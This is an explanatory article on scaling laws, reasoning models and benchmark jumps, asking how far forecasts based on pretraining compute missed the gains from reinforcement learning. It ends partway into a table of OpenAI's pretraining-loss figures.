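# Reasoning models and the limits of forecasting AI from pretraining compute

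## Background: scaling laws, reasoning models and what counts as a discontinuity

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. It learns to do this mostly by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, and such models soon raised scores in mathematics, coding and abstract puzzles. Many forecasts of AI progress had until then relied on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A short formula describes how models improve as computation is added to pretraining, but it does not cover the new gains.

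It is still unclear how badly this damages the forecasts. The question has had practical importance since November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that AI developers should compare their models by how well they predict text and use that measure to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures to begin the comparison. If large gains can arrive without changing that measure, standards tied to it will fail to account for them.

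### Pretraining and pretraining loss

Pretraining comes first and usually takes most of the computation. The developer splits a very large collection of text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns more probability to the token that actually comes next. Pachocki describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, since a system that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. Pretraining loss is the model's average error on this task, usually measured on text it has not seen.

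The error is defined as cross-entropy. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.02 after "I", "like" 0.20 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.05 after "I really like" (the probabilities are invented). The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, which gives 3.91, 1.61 and 3.00. Their average, 2.84, is the loss on this sentence. A better model that gave "chocolate" 0.10 would lower the average to 2.61. Laboratories also report the loss as log-perplexity, which is the same number. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 17, which is equivalent to choosing evenly among 17 tokens each time.

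Pretraining loss measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, as Raschka points out. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the loss is a property of the raw pretrained model and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers it a good tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a laboratory could double the finished model's mathematics score through later training without changing the pretraining loss.

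### The scaling law

Kaplan and a different group of colleagues had shown in 2020 that language models improve with size along a power law. They advised developers to put most of any extra computation into larger models: for ten times the compute, a model 5.5 times as large, on only 1.8 times as much text. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final loss L to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

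L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because natural text is partly unpredictable, and no amount of training can reduce it. A/N^α is the added loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on a finite sample for a finite number of steps. Training compute C, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), is about 6ND, because each parameter takes part in roughly two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and four more when the training program computes the correction.

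With C fixed, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative to zero shows that the loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. Since α and β turn out to be close, N and D should both grow roughly as the square root of compute, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but trained on about a fifth as much text, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test.

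The published constants needed a repair. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and found that the original fit did not match them. It implied about 70 tokens per parameter, at odds with the 20 that Chinchilla itself had used. The paper had rounded its constants too far, and the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, which one of Chinchilla's lead authors confirmed. The corrected law is

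L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Putting in 20 tokens per parameter and raising compute tenfold at each step, with Chinchilla in the middle row, gives the following.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^21 | 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.173 | |
| 5.9 × 10^22 | 22 billion | 443 billion | 2.053 | 0.120 |
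| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.079 |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.035 |

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss about two thirds as much as the previous one. All four increases together, a factor of ten thousand, reduce the loss by 13 percent. Ten times Chinchilla's compute would raise the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the correct token from 13.9 to 14.6 percent.

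The lower rows may be unreliable, because the largest models in the fit had 16 billion parameters and the standard error on the floor E is 0.03, nearly as much as the last fall in the table. The constants also apply to only one corpus and one tokenizer, so these losses aren't comparable with those that laboratories published in 2026. Developers have also moved on from the recipe of 20 tokens per parameter, which, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, is optimal only for reaching the lowest loss at a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use of a model has good reason to train a smaller one for longer, because it is cheaper to run. The law matters here as history, and because forecasters start by projecting how much compute developers will have and using the law to predict the loss.

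### From loss to a test score

A forecaster cannot tell from a loss of 1.921 whether a model will pass a mathematics exam, so they need a second curve that relates loss, or compute directly, to a test score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, citing earlier work by Owen, that scores on most tests follow a rough S shape as compute grows. Weak models get almost nothing right, scores then rise steeply, and the curve flattens again near the top.

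The S shape explains how such small changes in loss can matter so much. Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer equal 30 × (1.974 − loss), where 30 is an invented steepness. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 0 means 50 percent.) The five models in the table would then score about 0.3, 9, 50, 83 and 93 percent. The S shape also explains why early forecasts are so unreliable, since scores from models on the flat bottom of the curve give hardly any information about where the steep part begins.

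Forecasters fit the curve in this second link to finished models, which developers have trained further after pretraining. We can write the log-odds as 30 × (1.974 − L) + P, where P is the contribution of that further training. Forecasting from loss alone assumes that P is about the same for every model, so that the fitted curve already includes it. If P grows from one generation to the next, the forecasts will be too low, and the error will build up.

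P can be expressed as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to match it. In the toy example, a later method that lifts Chinchilla from 50 to 83 percent has a compute-equivalent gain of ten. The same lift in log-odds for the next model in the table is a gain of more than fifty, because the loss curve has flattened and further pretraining helps less. A large compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean that the new method is strong, or only that matching it through pretraining would take a lot of compute.

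Some recent evidence counts against the assumption that P is constant. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares reasoning models whose parameters are public. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores on a combined index of benchmarks still rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 percent interval 35 to 75). A forecaster who watched only the loss of these models would have missed about half of the progress. Ivanov doubts whether the figure carries over to the closed models of the leading laboratories. It also covers only the period since reasoning models appeared, so the assumption of a constant P may have been fair when people first made it.

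### Learning from checkable answers

Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards is the method that most strained the assumption. It starts with a pretrained model and a set of problems with known or testable answers. For example, a problem might be to find the last three digits of 7^100. The model makes several attempts, perhaps eight, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, 001. If two attempts match, they receive a reward of 1 and the other six receive 0. In a common version of the method, the training program then subtracts the average reward, 0.25, which leaves +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failures less so. It then moves to the next problem and repeats the process many times.

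Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, stresses in a primer on reasoning models that the reward contains little information. At least for DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the reward depended only on the final answer. The model got no credit for sound intermediate steps, and a lucky guess earned the same reward as a proof. The model still developed long chains of thought, the working it writes before its answer, because longer chains made it right more often and so training favoured them.

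If all eight attempts at a problem fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Pretraining therefore has to make the model good enough to be right sometimes. Raschka's view is similar: pretraining supplies the knowledge, and later training lets the model access it. This is close to calling the method elicitation, which means drawing out abilities a model already has. Experiments are needed to determine whether the method can also create new abilities.

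The check also has to be quick and easy to run. A proof assistant can verify a mathematical proof automatically, and a test suite can do much the same for a computer program, but a robot arm may need minutes for a single attempt at loading a dishwasher. Anyone who understood the method could therefore have guessed that its gains would be uneven across tasks. Those gains could also have been hard to detect from spending data. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about $1 million for R1's reinforcement learning, while leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on pretraining one model. On those figures, a forecaster tracking total training spending would have seen it rise by at most a tenth.

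Reasoning models also made inference compute important, meaning the computation a model uses while answering. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10^13 operations for an answer of 100 tokens and a hundred times that for a chain of thought of 10,000. Sampling many answers and choosing among them multiplies the compute again. According to Epoch AI, earlier models such as the original GPT-4 gained little from longer thinking, which became useful with reinforcement learning. A reasoning model's score therefore depends on how long it was allowed to think, which N and D in the scaling law do not measure.

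### Two measures that outlast single tests

Good models soon reach the top of any one test, so long trends need something broader. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests by assuming that the score of model m on benchmark b follows an S curve in the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and α_b measures how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities and difficulties together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using dates or compute. The public version of the index uses a different scale, on which Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 150 and OpenAI's earlier o3 at 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. Differences of a point or two between neighbouring models mean little. The largest simplification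 is using one number for all abilities. Claude models, for example, do better on a coding test than their index value implies, and worse on an image-based one.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, uses human working time instead. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from a few seconds to many hours, and timed skilled people on most of them. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each AI model attempts each task about eight times. A logistic regression then relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the current values, along with those for a stricter 80% version.

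The horizon is a rough measure. METR (2026) gives error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, wider for the newest models, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require operating a computer by sight. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

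### Three meanings of discontinuity

People who call reasoning models a discontinuity can mean quite different things. Take any measure of capability that has been rising in a straight line, a + bt, until some date T. Afterwards it follows

a + bt + J + c(t − T)

J is a one-time jump in level, after which growth may continue at the old rate. The other new term, c, is a lasting change in the slope, or growth rate. If an index rises by 10 points a year and a new method adds 5 points once, an old forecast falls half a year behind and stays there. If the rate doubles to 20 points a year, the forecast is one year behind after a year and three years behind after three. Six months after T, though, the index is 5 points above the old forecast in both cases. Telling them apart requires results from later models, which is a good reason to distrust early verdicts.

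OpenAI's loss figures contain a clear change in slope. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity on a fixed sample of the company's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026. This break is in pretraining itself and came well after reasoning models arrived. A jump and a change in slope can also occur together. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart of Anthropic's internal version of the index (AECI) and judged that a jump with the company's Mythos models fits well, provided the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. This is one forum user's reading of a chart with few points, but other series could also combine the two.

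The third meaning is a result that surprised forecasters, which depends on the forecasters as much as on the result. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best score on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects. Their average forecast was 57.1 percent for June 2022 and 63.4 percent for June 2023. Chinchilla reached 67.6 percent in March 2022, passing the June 2023 forecast more than a year early. Yet it involved no new kind of training and no more compute than Gopher, which had scored 60.0 percent. Hoffmann and colleagues had divided the same compute better. The opposite can also happen, when somebody has predicted a real acceleration.

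Whether a new method appears as a discontinuity also depends on the chart's horizontal axis. A method that raises scores at a given level of pretraining compute produces a break in a chart of scores against compute. A chart of scores against dates may show no break if the method's gains only make up for slowing gains from pretraining. A forecast based on pretraining compute can therefore fail badly even in a year when scores stay exactly on their trend over time.

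### The size of a jump, and the scale it is measured on

A jump of 5 points on one measure can't be compared directly with a doubling on another. Dividing each jump (J) by the measure's earlier yearly rate of progress (b) converts it into years of progress at that rate, J/b. On the AECI, for example, dprkay converts a gap of 1.6 to 1.7 points into three weeks of progress at 29 points a year.

The size of a jump depends on the model it is measured from. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier grows by 0.55 of their original units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67). At that rate, the rise from GPT-4.5, at 2.09, to GPT-5, at 2.65, is about one year of progress. OpenAI released the two models only about five months apart, which implies a jump of about seven months. However, o1 is a better starting point, because it had already reached 2.28 in December 2024 and GPT-4.5 was never at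 the frontier. From o1 to GPT-5, the index rose by eight months' worth of progress in eight months, so there is no jump. The growth rate should also come only from models released before the suspected break. The 0.55 estimate does not, because the trend it describes includes reasoning models. If a jump has already raised the estimated rate, dividing by that rate makes the jump look smaller than it was.

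The choice of scale can also create or hide an apparent jump. Suppose a series of models' log-odds on a test rise by exactly 1 every half-year, starting from −4. Their scores are 2, 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95 percent. Measured in percent correct, progress looks slow, then fast, then slow again, although log-odds rise at a constant rate. Percent correct can also hide a real jump. Going from 95 to 99 percent looks like a small improvement, but in log-odds it is as large as going from 50 to 84. Rescaling can't separate models at the very bottom or top of a test. Ho and colleagues note that the first GPT and GPT-2, despite their large difference in ability, would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and that o1 and o3 would both score close to perfect on the much easier WinoGrande.

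Log-odds have their own defects. On a test of 100 questions, one more correct answer raises the log-odds by 0.04 in the middle of the range but by 0.70 between 98 and 99. Guessing alone scores about 25 percent on a four-option test, and mistakes in the answer key keep the highest achievable score for a model that answers correctly below 100 percent. If most questions on a test are about equally hard, a smooth rise in ability lets a model answer nearly all of them at around the same point, so its score jumps in both percentage and log-odds.

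An index reduces these problems by pooling many tests, so that some are always in their steep range. But it does not guarantee that a point near the top is worth the same as one near the bottom. For example, Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in step with their index, so a steady gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a horizon that grows about 7.6-fold a year. This progress is a straight line when plotted in index points or on a logarithmic axis, but when plotted in hours it appears to surge in the last year of the chart, whichever year that is.

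## Benchmark scores before and after the first reasoning models

OpenAI published the first results for its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024 and let customers use an early version, o1-preview. The full o1 followed on 5 December. On 20 December OpenAI announced the next generation, o3, which the public could not yet use. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. The o3 that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025 was a different version from the one it had announced in December.

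The first reasoning models are usually compared with GPT-4o, OpenAI's best model before o1. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a 15-problem exam for strong high-school students, and FrontierMath contains much harder mathematics. Codeforces is a programming contest website that rates competitors on the Elo scale used in chess. SWE-bench Verified tests models on repairing 500 real faults in Python software, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles. The AIME and Codeforces scores for GPT-4o and o1 come from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The ARC-AGI-1 scores for o1 and the released o3 are for the medium thinking setting.

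| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | o3 announced, December 2024 | o3 released, April 2025 | Attempts and cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% | 96.7% | 91.6% | One answer per problem for GPT-4o and o1; unknown for o3 |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,673 | 2,724 | 2,706 | Up to 10 submissions for GPT-4o and o1; unknown for o3 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | 31% | 75.7% | 53% | One attempt for GPT-4o; one chain of thought ($0.79) for o1; six samples ($26) for the announced o3; unknown for the released o3 |
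| FrontierMath | under 2% | under 2% | 25.2% | about 10% | Unknown |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33% | 48.9% | 71.7% | 69.1% | Up to five tries at a patch; unknown for the released o3 |

GPT-4o's 33 percent on SWE-bench Verified is the difference between two published figures. OpenAI's December notes for developers (2024) list 41.3 percent for o1-preview and 48.9 percent for o1, and *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper by the company, puts GPT-4o 8.1 points below o1-preview. The same paper reports a test of an early o3 on Codeforces. The December AIME score for o3, 29 problems out of 30, comes from a news report, *OpenAI announces new o3 model* (2024). For the released model, *AgentMath* (2025) lists the AIME score, and the newsletter The Pulse gives the two programming scores.

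On the Elo scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one between two competitors, so ratings are a form of log-odds. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 was 865 points, or odds of about 145 to one. The gain from o1 to the early o3 was larger, at 1,051 points, or about 420 to one, and OpenAI announced it only three months after the first.

### Attempts and starting points

The number of attempts can greatly affect a model's score. On AIME, o1 scored 74.4 percent with one answer per problem, 83.3 percent when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64, and 93 percent when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. Without knowing how many attempts o3 had in December, we can't say how much of its lead over o1 came from a better model. But extra attempts don't explain o1's lead over GPT-4o, because GPT-4o's score rose only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent with the same 64-answer vote.

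OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. The system generated 10,000 candidate solutions for each part of a problem. It scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, and 362, just above the gold-medal threshold, when OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions. A later model, o3, scored 396 on the same problems within the limit of 50, choosing from about 1,000 samples and without the selection method that engineers had built for the o1 system. OpenAI's paper describes o3 writing a slow but simple program to check the output of its faster one, a strategy it learned during reinforcement learning. This comparison is stronger evidence of a real improvement than the AIME scores are, because o3 did better with fewer attempts.

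GPT-4o was also a weak starting point in mathematics. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) cites AIME scores of about 40 percent for DeepSeek V3, the base model for R1, and 71 percent for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from V3 by reinforcement learning alone. That gain of about 31 points is less than half the 65-point gap between GPT-4o and o1. Later non-reasoning models may not be reliable baselines either, because, as Epoch AI pointed out, developers can train them on reasoning models' written solutions. Epoch AI suspected from Grok-3's mathematics scores that xAI had done so.

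Before the o3 announcement, the best system on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified was a coding agent from Amazon, which scored 55 percent according to Epoch AI. The announced score for o3 was 17 points higher than the agent's, 23 points higher than o1's, and 38 points higher than GPT-4o's. Forecasters who track the best score on a test would have seen the 17-point jump, the smallest of the three.

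### ARC-AGI and the o3 result

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. In every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has two attempts to produce the second exactly. In one puzzle that Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, red line segments serve as axes and the solver has to draw cyan diamonds symmetrically around them. Each puzzle has its own rule, and none needs more background than counting, simple geometry and the idea of an object. Two people who tried the original hidden set scored 97 and 98 percent, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024*. Average online workers solve about 77 percent of a public set.

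Language models made very little progress on these puzzles for four years. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 2 percent in 2023 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) quotes these scores from Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize. Specialised programs did better. A brute-force search won the first contest in 2020 with 20 percent, and the record had risen only to 33 percent when the 2024 contest began. During that contest it rose to 55.5 percent. The leading teams achieved this by briefly training a model on each puzzle's examples before it answered.

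At first, reasoning models seemed to make little difference on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported a score of 18 percent for o1-preview and 14 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model from Anthropic that took about a tenth of the time. ARC Prize thought that o1 had memorised patterns of reasoning instead of answers, and would still struggle with problems that needed new patterns. Three months later, the December version of o3 scored 75.7 percent with six samples per puzzle and 87.5 percent with 1,024.

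François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, had long argued that larger language models would not solve them. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he called o3's result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and wrote that nobody could have obtained it by putting more compute into GPT-4. He didn't think o3 was a general intelligence, because it failed some puzzles that people find easy, and he expected it to score below 30 percent on the next version of the test. Chollet guessed that o3 searched through many chains of thought while a second model judged them, but OpenAI had not published the method.

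His remark about GPT-4 is convincing for pretraining compute, since four years of larger models had achieved so little, but less so for inference compute. Ryan Greenblatt, an independent entrant, had GPT-4o write about 2,000 short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the example pairs. This raised GPT-4o's score from 5 percent to 43 percent. Repeated attempts helped GPT-4o much more here than on AIME, probably because a program can use the example pairs to reject most wrong answers, which isn't possible on AIME.

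The December o3 also produced far more text than o1. ARC Prize counted an average of 7,000, 13,000 and 22,000 tokens per puzzle at o1's three thinking settings, which scored 20.5, 31 and 35 percent. With six samples, o3 used 335,000. A line fitted to o1's three results, with the log-odds of the score plotted against the logarithm of tokens, gives about 77 percent at 335,000 tokens, close to o3's actual score. Three points are weak evidence for such a long extrapolation, and the same line gives 99 percent for the 1,024-sample run, which scored 87.5. Still, much of the gap between o1 and o3 on this test may have come from more thinking rather than better thinking.

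ARC Prize now estimates that o3's reasoning cost $26 per puzzle in the six-sample run and $4,560 in the larger one, compared with the roughly $5 per puzzle it had paid people. The estimates have changed a lot because o3 had no public price in December. For the larger run, ARC Prize first suggested about $3,000 and then something closer to $30,000, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think*.

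### How much of the jump survived

Four months after the announcement, OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it was releasing was not the model ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model could read images, that OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, and that users could not give it as much inference compute. OpenAI had also trained the December model on about 300 (75 percent) of the public training puzzles. This was not cheating, because those puzzles exist to teach the format and the hidden ones follow different rules. But ARC Prize had no version without that training to test, so it's unclear how much the training helped.

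The released o3 scored 41 percent at its low setting and 53 percent at medium, with seven unanswered puzzles counted as failures. At the high setting it answered only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82 percent of those right. ARC Prize refused to treat this as a score because o3 tended to answer the easier puzzles first.

o3's FrontierMath score fell more between announcement and release. In December, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that every available model scored below 2 percent on the test and that o3 could pass 25 percent with "aggressive" inference compute. Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark* puts the figure at 25.2 percent. Epoch AI, which built the test, ran the released version of o3 in April and got about 10 percent. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* adds that OpenAI's December results had also included a lower-bound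 score, so the company had not hidden the range.

OpenAI had a further advantage on this test. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems, and that Epoch AI should have explained the relationship more clearly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI also has exclusive access to some of the problems. This access is a good reason to prefer the independent figure, although it is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems.

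The released o3 kept about 99 percent of the announced gain over GPT-4o on Codeforces, 94 percent on AIME, 93 percent on SWE-bench Verified, 68 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and a third on FrontierMath. In log-odds, the last two shares are higher, at roughly 75 and 60 percent. The shortfall on AIME is only one or two problems out of 30. OpenAI (2025) also tested the released model on a slightly different version of SWE-bench Verified, leaving out 23 tasks that would not run on its systems.

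The three scores that held up best all came from OpenAI, and outsiders measured the two that fell most. Even so, the scores on every test remain much higher than GPT-4o's. The FrontierMath score that Epoch AI measured is at least five times the best score before o3.

### The jump in years of earlier progress

ARC-AGI-1 has several years of scores from before reasoning models, so we can divide the jump in score by the earlier yearly rate, as with the indices. Language models went from 0 to 5 percent between 2020 and 2024, or 1.25 points a year. The December version of o3 scored 70.7 points higher than GPT-4o, which is 56.6 years of progress at that rate. OpenAI had released GPT-4o about seven months earlier, so we subtract 0.6 years and get a jump of 56 years.

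This number is not believable, because all the earlier models were on the flat bottom of the S curve. Log-odds should help, but GPT-3's score of zero has no finite log-odds, which leaves only GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The score rose from 2 to 5 percent in the roughly 14 months between them, a log-odds increase of 0.95, or 0.81 a year. Going from 5 to 75.7 percent is an increase of 4.08, which would take 5.0 years at that rate. Subtracting the seven months that actually passed leaves a jump of 4.4 years. The jump would be 8.4 years if GPT-4 had solved one more puzzle in a hundred, and 2.3 years if it had solved one fewer.

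We could also use the contest record. It rose by about 3.25 percentage points a year until the 2024 contest, and was 55.5 percent just before the o3 announcement.

| Earlier trend | Yearly rate | Jump to the December o3 (75.7%) | Jump to the released o3 (53%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, in points | 1.25 | 56 years | 37 years |
| Language models, in log-odds | 0.81 | 4.4 years | 2.9 years |
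| Contest record, in points | 3.25 | 6 years | none |

The contest entries faced a different hidden set of puzzles and ran on about $10 of compute each, so the last row is only a rough comparison. For language models that answer directly, without a search program around them, a few years of progress seems a reasonable estimate of the jump, though it could be off by a factor of two or more in either direction. Compared with the best earlier ARC score by any method, the December jump was smaller, and the released model did not set a record.

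### Tests that moved little

OpenAI's September 2024 results also include tests on which o1 hardly improved. The table gives gains in log-odds, and all scores are for one attempt.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% | 3.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.3% | 94.8% | 2.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 2.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 1.0 |
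| MMMU (questions with images) | 69.1% | 78.2% | 0.5 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 63.8% | 73.9% | 0.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 0.3 |
| MMLU (broad academic knowledge) | 88.0% | 90.8% | 0.3 |

The three parts of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, are especially informative because they share a format and a level of difficulty. Physics gained over six times as much as biology, probably because the physics questions need more calculation, while the biology questions depend more on what the model already knows. The biology row is noisy, though, because it covers few questions. Mistakes in MMLU's answer key may also hide part of the gain on that benchmark.

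Factual recall barely changed between o1-preview and o1. In its December notes, OpenAI reported scores of 42.4 percent for o1-preview and 42.6 percent for o1 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and 42.0 and 79.2 percent on AIME. This fits Raschka's view that pretraining supplies a model's knowledge. But both are reasoning models, so the comparison can't show whether the earlier step from GPT-4o to o1-preview improved recall.

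OpenAI showed its human trainers anonymous answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview to open-ended prompts. The trainers strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. Gains were also more modest on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 programming projects that resemble ordinary development work, even though the solutions can be checked automatically. There, o1-preview improved on GPT-4o's first-attempt success rate by about 10 percent, and o1 added another 3 percent to reach 63.9 percent.

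On ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor from March 2025, GPT-4.5 and the reasoning model o3-mini both scored 0 percent and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.3 percent, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*. The released o3 scored 1.9 percent at its low setting and 2.9 percent at medium, far below even Chollet's ceiling of 30 percent. We can't tell from scores this close to zero whether reasoning training helped. Scores on the first ARC test were similarly low when GPT-4o got 5 percent.

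### Where the benchmarks stand in late 2026

Later models soon surpassed these scores. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that by August 2025 the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models scored 95.8 percent on AIME 2024 without tools, higher than the released o3, and 2,622 on Codeforces with tools. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, updated since) lists GPT-5.2 at 100 percent on AIME 2025.

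By early 2026 the best systems had passed 96 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and reached 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The best score on a preview of ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games, was about 13 percent. Vahdati and colleagues also report that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 for about $12 per puzzle, compared with about $4,500 for the December o3. They attribute most of that saving to running fewer attempts in parallel.

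The top FrontierMath score was 40.7 percent at the end of 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026 on the revised Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The top score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9 percent by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct fixes.

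## The laboratories' records of pretraining loss, 2022 to 2026

Benchmark scores show that models improved sharply between GPT-4o and o3, but not which stage of training produced the improvement. Pretraining losses can help to identify the stage, but the leading laboratories kept them secret for years. OpenAI published its record, which goes back to GPT-3.5, on 22 November 2026. Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own, which starts with Claude 1 in March 2023. OpenAI's record shows that pretraining loss barely changed when its first reasoning models arrived. In 2026 the loss began to fall several times faster than before, but progress in capabilities did not speed up to match.

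### What the two companies measured

OpenAI's record covers 13 models. Cotra and Denain explain that it gives the log-perplexity of each base model (the model after pretraining but before any further training) on one fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase. OpenAI kept this text out of the training data, so a model can't do well by memorising it.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37 percent. For GPT-4 the figure is 40 percent, and for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026 with a loss of 0.761, it is 47 percent. These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's, mainly because code is more repetitive than ordinary prose.

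Anthropic also used its own code, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes, and its losses run from 0.313 down to 0.225. These figures don't show that Claude is the better predictor, because one company's code may contain more boilerplate than the other's, and a tokenizer that cuts text into smaller pieces makes each guess easier. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) adds that the two companies use different units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. A slope of 0.02 a year at one company can't be compared with a slope of 0.02 at the other. We can compare how many times faster each company's loss falls in one period than in another, because a change of units cancels out of that ratio.

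The tables below combine the losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. Most of the values come from an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
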